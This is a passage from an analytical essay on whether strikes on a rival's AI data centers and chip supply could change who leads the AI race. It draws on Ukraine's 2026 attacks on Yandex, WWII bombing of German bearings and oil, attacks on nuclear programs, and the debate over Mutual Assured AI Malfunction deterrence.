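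The dispute also shows how little the attacker could know about the damage. Ukraine had videos of the fires and public reports of the outages, but it could not see from outside whether soot had reached the circuit boards. Even the effect on services could be exaggerated. President Zelenskyy suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, which others soon disputed. A government trying to work out how many months it had gained in a race would have had to choose between an estimate of years and a claim of no damage.

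### What Russia had to lose

An A100 does about a third of the AI work of an H100, so the three supercomputers together could do the work of about 1,200 H100s. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and could in principle have done a year of the three machines' work in about six hours. Yandex also trains on other servers, so this ratio overstates the gap between the two companies, but the three supercomputers were still too small to be important to the world's AI.

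They had been falling behind long before Ukraine attacked them. Chervonenkis fell from the world's 19th most powerful listed supercomputer in November 2021 to the 101st in June 2026. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020 and has since replaced it with several faster generations, which Western sanctions prohibit Yandex from buying. German Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, calls the difficulty of buying modern chips the biggest reason Russia lags in AI.

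Sanctions could also make the same strike hurt Russia for longer than it would hurt the United States. Russian companies import chips through intermediaries, who charge high prices and must be willing to risk sanctions themselves. Sberbank is in talks with Chinese chipmakers, but one of its deputy chiefs told Reuters that Nvidia's control of CUDA, the software most AI programs depend on, was an even bigger problem than the chips. A Russian company that switched suppliers would also have to adapt its programs.

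Even so, an estimate of years seems too pessimistic for this loss. Russia could replace 3,600 old A100s with about 150 servers containing eight H100s each, and smugglers have moved Nvidia servers to China despite American controls. The price would be high, but Yandex had revenue of 1.17 trillion rubles in the first nine months of 2026. A delay of years is easier to believe for a sanctioned country that had lost hundreds of thousands of chips, which no smuggling network could quietly replace.

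Estimates of how far behind Russia was before the attacks also differ. Sberbank says Russian models trail the American and Chinese leaders by up to nine months. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university that puts the gap at as much as three to five years. Sberbank sells one of the Russian models, so it has an interest in a low figure. The university may also have been judging the country's whole AI industry, including chips and engineers, while the bank compared finished models.

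The lower figure is less impressive than it sounds. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months, so a Russian company could stay about that close by downloading and adapting one. Even without a training cluster, Yandex could offer its users a competitive assistant if it had enough chips to run another developer's model.

Russia was already behind on either estimate, and damage to Yandex could not change who was ahead of it. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further but to have minimal effect on the global race. Ukraine was not trying to overtake Russia in AI, so its strikes did not need to pass the test for reversing a lead. It could count them as a success if they disrupted the Russian economy for three weeks.

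The attacks could make more difference to the competition inside Russia. Sberbank's best working AI supercomputer is in Moscow and was not at the site Ukraine hit. If Yandex spends the winter cleaning circuit boards while that machine keeps running, Sberbank's GigaChat could pull ahead of YandexGPT. But that would limit the delay for Russia as a whole, because Sberbank would reach the next capability first.

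## Earlier attacks on industrial and nuclear bottlenecks

Older campaigns against industry and nuclear programs show how a country adapts over several years, which the attacks of 2026 are too recent to do. In Germany's case, investigators could also read the country's own records afterwards. The American raids on German ball-bearing factories in 1943 are the classic attempt to cripple an enemy by destroying one small industry.

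### The ball-bearing raids

Germany needed ball bearings for its aircraft, tanks and most other machinery. In December 1942 the US Army Air Forces formed a committee to find the industries whose destruction would weaken Germany soonest. The committee asked how much of each product Germany needed, how much it had in stock, what could replace it, and how long a loss would take to affect the army. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the members included a banker and a historian but no specialist in industrial engineering.

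The committee's report of March 1943 ranked ball bearings second among targets, after aircraft. About half of the Axis supply came from factories around one town, Schweinfurt. It believed that manufacturers couldn't practically stockpile bearings, and it expected Germany to start feeling the loss within a month. The bombing plan based on the report was supposed to eliminate 76 percent of bearing production.

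American bombers first hit the bearing factories at Schweinfurt on August 17, 1943. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official team that collected factory records in Germany, found that bearing output there in September fell to 35 percent of its pre-raid level. If Germany's other bearing factories kept working normally, the country lost about a third of its bearing production that month. A second raid in October again did severe damage. But the Americans lost 36 of 200 bombers in the first raid and 62 of 228 in the second, and they did not return for four months.

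The Germans used the time to appoint an official who could requisition any workers and materials he needed, and he began to spread production over more sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on stocks that the American committee had thought did not exist. The raids had damaged the machines inside the factories much less than the buildings. Output was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

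Imports replaced some of the lost bearings. *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?* (2012) puts direct Swedish exports at about 10 percent of German supplies, and Maxwell Air Force Base's *‘Black Thursday’* says Germany could also get bearings from Switzerland. These imports were too small to explain how Germany got through the loss of a third of its supply.

The raids may have failed because Germany could do without the lost bearings, or because the bombers stopped too soon. Arthur Harris, who led the British bomber force, had expected little from such raids. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* reports that he dismissed bottleneck industries as "panacea targets". Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, seems to have disagreed. In answers from July 1945 that appear to be his, reproduced in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022),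 he said that attacks on the chemical industry would have been enough to defeat Germany, and that ball bearings were a target of the same kind. The raids show that two heavy attacks followed by a four-month pause were not enough, but not what a steady campaign would have done.

### The campaign against oil

The Allies ran a steady campaign against German oil. Germany had little natural oil, so it made most of its fuel, including nearly all its aviation gasoline, in a small number of synthetic fuel plants. Bombers began attacking these plants in May 1944, after long-range escort fighters had largely defeated the German air force.

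The plants' output fell from 316,000 tons of fuel a month when the attacks began to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs and new underground plants. They worked quickly at Leuna, the largest plant.

| Attacks on Leuna in 1944 | Production restarted | Highest output before the next attack |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | After about 10 days | Partial |
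| May 28 | After 6 days | 75% of capacity |
| July 7 | After 2 days | 53% |
| July 20 | After 3 days | 35% |
| Seven attacks, July 28 to October 7 | October 14 | 28%, after a small raid on November 2 |
| Six more in November and December | Mostly kept running | 15%, in January 1945 |

No single attack kept Leuna closed for long, but 22 attacks held its output to an average of 9 percent of capacity over the last year of the war. Bombers dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on the plant, 50 percent more than on the whole ball-bearing industry. The synthetic oil plants were too big and complicated to disperse, and the underground ones were unfinished when the war ended.

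Germany used up its fuel stocks in about six months. The air force cut pilot training, and in early 1945 the army massed 1,200 tanks against a Soviet advance and then had no gasoline to move them. The attacks also did unplanned damage, because the fuel plants supplied most of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, needed for explosives, and the hydrogen for its largest synthetic rubber plant. The American committee had ranked oil only third, partly because it overlooked these connections.

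It is unclear how much of this the bombers could have achieved alone, because Soviet troops took Germany's Romanian oil supply in August 1944 and armies were advancing from both sides. A fuel shortage matters most when an army has to fight during it. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, argues that attacks on an economy worked together with battles and were never a substitute for them.

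### Why planners overrate indispensable goods

In 1962, the economist Mancur Olson argued that the ball-bearing failure occurred because planners mistook an indispensable use for an indispensable good. Germany needed some ball bearings, but as the economic historian Mark Harrison explains on VoxEU, it also used many where a plain bearing would do. When supplies fell, manufacturers substituted plain bearings there and kept the ball bearings for machines that could not run without them. The government also moved workers and equipment from less important industries to rebuild the lost capacity.

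Olson criticized planning models in which every tank needs a fixed quantity of every input. In such a model, losing a third of the bearings means losing a third of the tanks. The earlier formula for researchers and compute makes the same assumption when its elasticity of substitution is zero.

He also accepted that substitution has limits. It works best in a rich economy, where any good has many unimportant uses, and when the attacker cuts off only part of the supply. A simple calculation shows why the second condition matters so much. If f is the fraction of supply lost, e the fraction of normal use that the country can do without, and stocks equal m months of normal use, the stocks last

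m / (f − e) months.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country can cut its use of a product by 20 percent and has two months' normal use in stock. If it loses a third of its supply, as Germany did with bearings in September 1943, the stocks last 15 months. If it loses 95 percent, as Germany did with synthetic fuel a year later, they last less than three. The second loss is not quite three times as large as the first, but the stocks run out almost six times as fast.

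Olson's argument fits both campaigns, though he made it knowing how they had ended. Germany was already using synthetic fuel as a substitute for the natural oil it lacked, so it had no obvious second substitute. The bearing raids support him less clearly than he thought, because the pause gave Germany time to rebuild. Harrison reports better evidence from a British comparison of 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing. Between April 1943 and June 1944, total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7 percent short of the others, but war production fell only 6 percent short, with civilians bearing more than half of the damage.

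German sources estimated that moving aircraft production to scattered sites reduced the potential output of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. That is a far larger loss from dispersal than the 4 to 17 percent of chip time that INTELLECT-1 lost to waiting. Harrison and Voth, comparing Britain and Germany under economic attack, conclude that the German economy eventually cracked, after the Allies had spent far more time and effort than they expected.

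Planners can also underrate a target. The American committee gave electricity a low priority because power networks can draw on many plants. German officials later said they had worried throughout the war that the Allies would discover how vulnerable those networks were. The official history attributes the committee's mistake to a lack of information about Germany. The committee had used British experience in the Blitz to judge how well power plants would survive bombing, and it had relied partly on American experience when it picked ball bearings as targets.

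### Three attacks on nuclear programs

Attacks on nuclear programs are closer to the AI case because they usually aim to delay a capability the target doesn't have yet. The three best-known cases differ in method, but in each the first claims of success were larger than later evidence supports.

| Target | Delay claimed | Later estimates | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | At least ten years | Mixed; Iraq was close to a bomb ten years later | A secret weapons program |
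| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2009–10 (Stuxnet) | 18 months to 2 years | Little or none | Replaced the damaged machines and doubled their number |
| Iran's enrichment sites, June 2025 | Program "obliterated" | A few months to 2 years | Stopped cooperating with inspectors |

#### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Many American and Israeli officials came to see the raid as a complete success. Dick Cheney, defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier. Amos Yadlin, one of those pilots and later Israel's head of military intelligence, wrote that Iraq's program was "never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*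 calls this deeply misleading at best, because the raid convinced Iraq's leaders that they needed a nuclear deterrent.

The historical evidence mostly supports the critics. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses Iraqi sources to show that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but also forced that program to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, yet Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon ten years later, when the Gulf War interrupted the program.

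Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb therefore depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. If Iraq would have started a weapons program anyway, the raid closed off an easier route and perhaps delayed the bomb by several years. Otherwise, the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer, and D, the delay to the rival, was negative. The raid's defenders can fairly reply that Iraq had no bomb during the 1991 Gulf War, when it mattered. But Iraq brought on that war by invading Kuwait, which the Israeli planners of 1981 could not have counted on.

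#### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that reached the control systems at Natanz, the Iranian plant where centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while the operators saw normal readings. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it, but neither has officially admitted this.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in 2010 that the Stuxnet malware might have destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges, or roughly one in nine. In 2012 the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials believed it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but that other experts doubted this. Ivanka Barzashka also disputed the delay in a 2013 RUSI Journal article, using inspectors' data to show that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown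 during the period when Stuxnet was supposed to be holding it back. She argued that the malware had mainly led Iran to protect its sites better.

Iran replaced the broken machines within months and kept expanding the program. It might have expanded faster without Stuxnet, so rising output doesn't prove there was no delay. But losing one machine in nine, when the program was about to double in size, could hardly have delayed it by two years by itself. The attackers also could not use the method again in the same way, because security researchers had published a detailed account of how it worked.

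#### The strikes on Iran

In December 2024, *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (Messmer 2024) cited Osirak as a warning about the risks of miscalculation. Israel attacked Iran's program six months later, and on June 22, 2025, the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan.

President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which leaked within days, put the delay at only a few months. The director of the CIA then cited new intelligence that several key facilities would take years to rebuild, and in July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

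These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Rebuilding everything the bombs destroyed could take years, but Iran would not need all of it to make a few weapons. According to the IAEA, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent just before the attack. The agency estimates that one bomb requires about 42 kilograms of this material, enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten. If most of the stock survived, a small hidden plant could finish enriching it. If the strikes buried it beyond reach, the longer estimates are more plausible.

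Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and by November inspectors still could not verify where its uranium was. The attackers had destroyed much of what they could see but had lost track of the uranium, which mattered most. Unlike Iraq in 1981, Iran had also mastered enrichment long before it was attacked. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer argues that attacking a single research reactor can have very different results from attacking a country that is mastering the whole process. Bombs can destroy such a country's equipment without removing its knowledge of how to build more.

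The United States and Israel attacked the program again, among other targets, when they went to war with Iran in February 2026. Only eight months had passed since the first strikes, so nobody can know whether Iran would have needed two years to recover from them. Further bombing can do more damage to buildings and centrifuges, but as long as inspectors cannot account for the enriched uranium, any estimate of the total delay includes a guess about where it is.

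### The wider record

Famous cases can mislead because people remember the raids that seemed to work, so *Attacking the Atom* compares attacks across countries to examine whether bombing nuclear facilities affects the spread of nuclear weapons. There are few cases to compare. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. It concludes that such attacks are rare, but that governments have considered them often enough for the danger of preventive war to be real.

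Most of the attacks fell on four programs, those of Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. None is known to have produced a nuclear bomb, but causes other than bombing explain much of this. Germany lost the war. After the Gulf War, inspectors dismantled Iraq's program on the ground, which no air raid had done. Syria is the strongest evidence that a single strike can end a program. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, before it began operating, and Syria never rebuilt it. But Syria had depended on North Korean help to build the reactor, had no similar facility elsewhere, and was in a civil war within four years.

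The attack on Germany's nuclear program is the clearest case in which the attackers thought they were in a race. The Allies feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and they knew its scientists relied on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water. The plant was running again within months, so American bombers attacked it that November, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock to Germany.

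The operations stopped the supply but didn't change who got the bomb first. Germany had decided in 1942 against a full-scale effort to build one, and the Allies were far ahead. In terms of the earlier test, the Allies had greatly underestimated R, the time the rival still needed. The operations made sense given what the Allies knew, and the Allies gave up little to carry them out. But a government that gives up much more to overtake an AI rival could be making the same mistake.

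By contrast, the United States had nuclear weapons, and Israel was widely believed to have them, when they carried out the best-known attacks on the other three programs. They wanted to keep a rival from catching up, so any useful delay counted as a success. Iran and Iraq, which bombed each other's unfinished reactors during their war in the 1980s, had no nuclear weapons, but neither was close to building one. None of these attacks tested whether a country that is behind can take the lead by bombing its rival.

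### How far the lessons apply to AI

Repeated attacks did the most damage in Germany, and in the simulation of strikes on compute, destroying most new chips every month was likewise by far the most effective attack. But the Allies could bomb Leuna 22 times because they controlled the air and were already fighting a total war. A disabling strike is supposed to be limited, so a government planning one would have to assume that it would resemble Schweinfurt, with one or two heavy attacks followed by a long pause.

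AI chips also differ from oil because they aren't consumed in use. An army burns fuel every day, so it stops when deliveries and stocks run out. A country that gets no new chips keeps the ones it has, and falls behind only because its computing capacity stops growing. Electricity is the AI input most like oil, because a data center needs it constantly and can hardly store it. But electricity has more substitutes than oil, since an operator can bring in generators or shift work to a site with a different supply.

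AI compute would recover much faster than German bearing output did, because it grows so quickly. Bearing output took about a year to recover. A country whose compute doubles every seven months would more than triple its stock in that time. If it lost a third of its chips once, as Germany lost a third of its bearings, and deliveries continued, it would be about four months behind at first and less than two months behind seven months later. German arms production was also growing, but more slowly. It more than tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, which amounts to doubling about every 18 months.

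The equipment in an AI data center is more fragile than the equipment in a bearing factory. Many of the machine tools at Schweinfurt survived when the roof fell in, but smoke and water can ruin computing equipment, which accounts for most of a data center's cost. The owner can't count on reusing it, so recovery depends on new chips. The plants that make chips are more like Leuna. They are large and complicated, few other plants can do the same work, and an owner can't easily divide one among small workshops.

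Olson's argument applies well to the United States, which has a large reserve of compute outside the leading laboratory, much as German industry had inessential uses of bearings that it could cut to avoid a shortage. It applies less well to a country that has already gathered its chips into one project, or to a supplier such as ASML that has no competitor.

The bombing of Germany offers no real parallel to software. The closest nuclear parallel is Iran's enriched uranium, which is compact, took years to produce, and may have survived the destruction of the plants that made it. But Iran has only one stock, and an attacker who finds it can end the problem for some time, whereas a laboratory can keep copies of its model weights and code in ten places. Inspectors can also weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but nobody outside the laboratory can count the copies of a file.

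The Osirak raid suggests another danger, because it gave Iraq more reason to want a bomb. Most leading AI projects in 2026 are run by companies competing for customers and investors. A foreign attack on one of them could persuade its government to take over the rest, give them money and priority, and hide the work. The rival would then have fewer chips but be much more determined, and the attacker would know less about its work than before the strike.

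## Retaliation, timing and the credibility of a strike

A state doesn't have to attack a rival's AI project if a threat is enough to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this idea. But the rival has to believe the threat, and that depends on whether the attacker could tolerate the consequences of a strike.

### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country that alone had superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, and that everyone would be in danger if it lost control of the system. Other countries would therefore want to stop the project before it finished. The paper argues that they could, because AI development relies on large, exposed data centers and poorly guarded software. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance.

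The possible attacks form an escalation ladder: espionage, covert sabotage by insiders or hackers, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. MIRI notes that escalating in steps gives the target several chances to back down and lets the attacker see whether milder measures are enough.

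To keep this from turning into war, states would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centers far from cities, avoid fortifying them, and learn to tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs consumer chatbots. Inspections would come later. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no people involved.

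In an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney reduces the argument to three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it hold:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. China therefore carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

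Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks successfully and the United States doesn't back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). These are one analyst's guesses, but if they are reasonable, the dangerous outcome is about two-thirds as likely as the one MAIM is meant to produce.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list what made MAD effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons survive to make retaliation nearly certain. An AI project, by contrast, advances gradually and possibly in secret,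 and an attack on it may be hard to trace and may not work.

The first detailed criticism of MAIM came from RAND within days of its publication. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questioned whether the threat was credible or stabilizing. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM asks both sides to be ready to strike first.

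Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the nuclear comparison was only a teaching aid and that the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program is a closer parallel. They argue that under MAIM, a state attacks because a project threatens it, not because somebody attacked it first, so the threat doesn't depend on surviving a first strike. It doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur either, since expecting somebody to interfere may be enough to make a government hold back.

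That answers the objection that MAIM isn't MAD, but the Iranian parallel is hardly reassuring. Five months after the parallel was published, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and bombed its nuclear program again. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Whether a rival can see the danger in time

A state has to know what its rival is doing before it can decide to stop it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons why this is difficult:

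- Chips and data centers are easy to count but don't reveal better algorithms.
- A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence services can report it.
- Many laboratories work at many sites. The United States alone has at least a dozen that develop frontier models.
- Spying on a project to judge its progress looks the same as spying to copy it, so the observation can itself cause a crisis.

His best evidence is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior officials in two American administrations. A secret government project would be harder to follow than a company that publishes its models.

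Even good intelligence produces many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of beginning a real bid for superintelligence in any year. An intelligence service detects 90 percent of real bids but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. In 1,000 such years, it would detect 45 of the 50 real bids and raise 95 false alarms, so only 32 percent of its warnings would be right. If it reduced false alarms to 2 percent without missing more real bids, 70 percent would be right. A state that attacked on every warning would still hit a project that wasn't a bid for superintelligence almost one time in three.

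Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility into rivals' progress is dangerous but say it would be just as dangerous without MAIM, because rivals would still fear each other's progress. They have a point, and the inspections they propose would help, but a mistaken report of a rival's progress does more harm when a government has prepared an attack and publicly promised to act on such reports.

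They also disagree with their critics about how much warning there would be. They say most forecasts put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years, while Arnold worries about a takeoff lasting days or hours. In the model by Chan and colleagues, software quality takes 4.5 months to double for the first time after full automation. If spies took two months to notice the automation and a government took another month to decide, the strike would come six weeks before that doubling, which is enough time if nobody hesitates.

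### What the threat has to achieve

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds serious problems with most of them in MAIM.

| Condition | Difficulty for MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival can't take the unwanted step without crossing the red line | A general improvement in AI also improves its ability to do AI research |
| The other side can monitor the line | Developers themselves can't fully predict what a new model will do |
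| The other side can communicate the line clearly | Automation of research increases gradually |
| The attacker is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage probably causes only delay |
| The attacker is willing to carry it out | Open attacks risk escalation |
| The harm outweighs what the rival hopes to gain | The rival may hope for lasting dominance |
| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Uncertainty may make leaders cautious or reckless |

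MIRI also sees the plan as circular, because a state would threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspections but would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can deter. Nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid, although Washington has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. IAPS gives a similar example from Europe, where Russia doesn't know which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but is still more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired. But in both examples the vague threat protects a country's own territory. The American threat would also apply to a Chinese cyberattack on AI data centers, so it may deter the strikes MAIM relies on as much as it supports the case for MAIM.

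The sixth condition is the hardest. Rehman and colleagues object that a country which gives up its AI program under threat loses about as much as one whose program is destroyed, so it might as well keep going. Suppose success would be worth V to the rival, a strike would stop the project with probability q, and the strike would cause other harm worth H. The rival can expect

(1 − q)V − qH

if it continues and nothing if it stops. If H is zero, it should continue as long as there is any chance that the strike will fail. The threat deters only if H is larger than V(1 − q)/q.

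| Chance that the strike stops the project | Other harm needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 50% | As much as success is worth |
| 80% | A quarter as much |
| 95% | About a twentieth as much |

An attacker that is unsure its strike would work has to threaten something besides the AI project. MIRI reaches the same conclusion and warns that relying on such threats moves MAIM from preventing an action to punishing it, which is usually more likely to escalate.

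The result changes if both sides stop. Suppose success is worth 100 to the rival, the strike has a 50 percent chance of working, and a strike that works does another 20 in harm. Continuing is then worth 40 on average, so the rival should accept an agreement that also stops the attacker from racing if it values that agreement at more than 40. Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest argument takes this form, because they see deterrence as a way to reach enforceable agreements. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how highly each government values a world in which nobody wins.

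They add that threats could help even against a government determined to race. The threats might push it toward safer methods, or make it divert money from research to protecting its sites. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other covertly. Both sides' projects slowed down, but neither stopped. MIRI calls this a limited sample, and players in a game don't face real retaliation.

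### When to strike

An attack on chip factories does the most damage early, before a government has much evidence that the rival's project is dangerous. The next table combines the evidence and the damage for two kinds of attack. The first permanently cuts the supply of new chips by 90 percent. The second destroys 90 percent of installed chips once, after which construction continues on schedule. As before, compute doubles every seven months, and ten times as much compute makes research five times faster. The figures for the attacker's confidence that the project is dangerous are invented, and the last two columns multiply them by the delay.

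| Months until the rival finishes | Attacker's confidence | Delay from stopping new chips | Delay from destroying installed chips | Expected useful delay, new chips | Expected useful delay, installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20% | 14 months | 2.2 months | 2.8 months | 0.4 months |
| 12 | 50% | 4.9 months | 3.3 months | 2.5 months | 1.7 months |
| 6 | 75% | 1.2 months | 3.4 months | 0.9 months | 2.6 months |
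| 3 | 90% | 0.3 months | 2.9 months | 0.3 months | 2.6 months |

The dilemma is severe for an attack on chip factories, which loses most of its effect while the attacker waits for proof. A strike on data centers causes about the same delay whenever it happens, and waiting makes the attacker surer of its target. But that delay is always short, and waiting leaves the attacker with more to destroy, since the rival's compute grows eightfold between the first and last rows of the table. A rival close to finishing can also give its surviving chips to one laboratory, which nearly canceled the delay in the simulation.

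MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to advanced chip production or the concentration of compute needed for frontier AI. Factories and data centers are easier to monitor than a laboratory's research, and an attack at that stage does more damage. But states would be threatening war over facilities that also serve ordinary businesses. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments still regard AI training as legitimate and missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable. An agreement that banned large facilities could change this, because a secret data center would then be evidence of cheating regardless of what it was running.

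Fear of being attacked can also determine when a country strikes. Arnold describes a spiral in which each country expects an attack and tries to attack first. If a country would lose 4 units by attacking first and 10 by being attacked first, it should attack once it thinks the other side is more than 40 percent likely to do so. Its preparations raise the other side's estimate of the chance of an attack, which leads to more preparations. Rehman and colleagues call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

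### What retaliation does to the lead

The earlier examples mostly assumed that the attacker lost nothing. Retaliation may make the attacker's own delay (S in the test R + D > A + S) large.

In the standard example, a strike that destroyed 90 percent of the rival's compute and interrupted construction for six months narrowly worked, delaying the rival's arrival until month 20.8. The table shows what happens if the rival hits back at once.

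| Damage to the attacker's compute | Attacker's delay (S) | Attacker arrives | First (rival arrives in month 20.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Month 20 | Attacker, by 0.8 months |
| 30%, once | 0.8 months | Month 20.8 | Neither |
| 50%, once | 1.4 months | Month 21.4 | Rival, by 0.6 months |
| 90%, once | 2.6 months | Month 22.6 | Rival, by 1.8 months |
| 90%, and construction stops for six months | 8.3 months | Month 28.3 | Rival, by 7.5 months |

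A counterstrike that destroyed a third of the attacker's compute would be enough to restore the rival's lead. If the two sides did the same damage to each other, both would finish more than eight months later than if neither had attacked, and the rival's lead would shrink only from eight months to 7.5.

The attacker could avoid this result by stopping the rival's construction for much longer. If the interruption lasted a year, the rival would arrive in month 26.3, and the attacker could be delayed by up to six months and still avoid it. But the attacker couldn't count on such a long interruption during a war, when the rival would have strong reason to rebuild.

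### Unequal reach

China is more likely than the United States to want such a strike because it is behind, but it would find the strike harder to carry out. The United States has far more compute, so destroying 90 percent of it means hitting many more targets, most of them across the Pacific. China also has nothing near the United States comparable to the American bases and aircraft carriers near China.

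An American counterstrike would be easier. To remove 30 percent of the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, the United States would have had to destroy about 300,000 H100-equivalents. China would have had to destroy more than 4 million to remove the same share from the five largest American owners.

The United States is better able to strike but has less to gain, since it is already ahead. If it is 12 months from the capability and China is 20, it doesn't need a strike to get there first. It might still attack to extend its lead, or because it feared what China would do with a powerful system even after getting one second. It could also withstand more retaliation, since it would stay ahead unless retaliation delayed it by at least eight months more than the strike delayed China.

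IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because Russia can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say a country in that position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

### The risk of nuclear war

The test measures S in months, which makes no sense for a nuclear war. China, Russia and the United States all have nuclear weapons, and no gain of a few months could make up for losing several cities. A government would therefore have to judge this risk separately, before working out who would finish first.

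Wildeford and Delaney think the danger of nuclear retaliation might deter China from striking. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

A conventional missile attack meant to be limited could also look like the start of a nuclear one. IAPS notes that China seems unable to launch long-range missiles at the United States in a way that would assure Washington they weren't nuclear. American commanders would have only minutes to decide what was coming.

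Cyberattacks avoid that misunderstanding and are already common between these governments, so threats to use them are the most credible on the ladder. But they may fail, and the target can fix a weakness after discovering it. Attacks higher on the ladder are more likely to cause a real delay, but threats to use them are less credible because the attacker is less likely to accept the consequences.

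A war over Taiwan could change this. IAPS argues that attacks on AI sites would seem less outlandish if Chinese and American forces were already fighting. Once each side was bombing the other's bases, such attacks might do little further political damage. But they would then be part of a general war, whose outcome would probably matter more to both countries than a few months of AI progress.

### Who gains while both rebuild

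If both sides lost 90 percent of their compute and stopped building for a year, the rival would reach the capability in month 26.3 and the attacker in month 34. A third country that was 25 months away, and had been last of the three, would now finish first.

It is hard to name such a country. Russia was already behind before the 2026 attacks and can't easily buy chips. If the fighting also stopped production in Taiwan, a third country would receive few new chips. More plausibly, American or Chinese researchers might move to a country with surviving data centers, which would give the host more influence over the result.

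A third country could also start the conflict. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another state's methods and make a cyberattack almost impossible to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an untraced attack can still slow a project. But if Russia sabotaged an American laboratory and the United States blamed China, the two leading AI powers might attack each other while Russia lost nothing.

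### Whether the rival races harder

If a strike drove the rival to centralize and hide its work, as the Osirak raid drove Iraq to do with its nuclear program, the next strike would be harder to plan, though the attacker would have more reason to want one.

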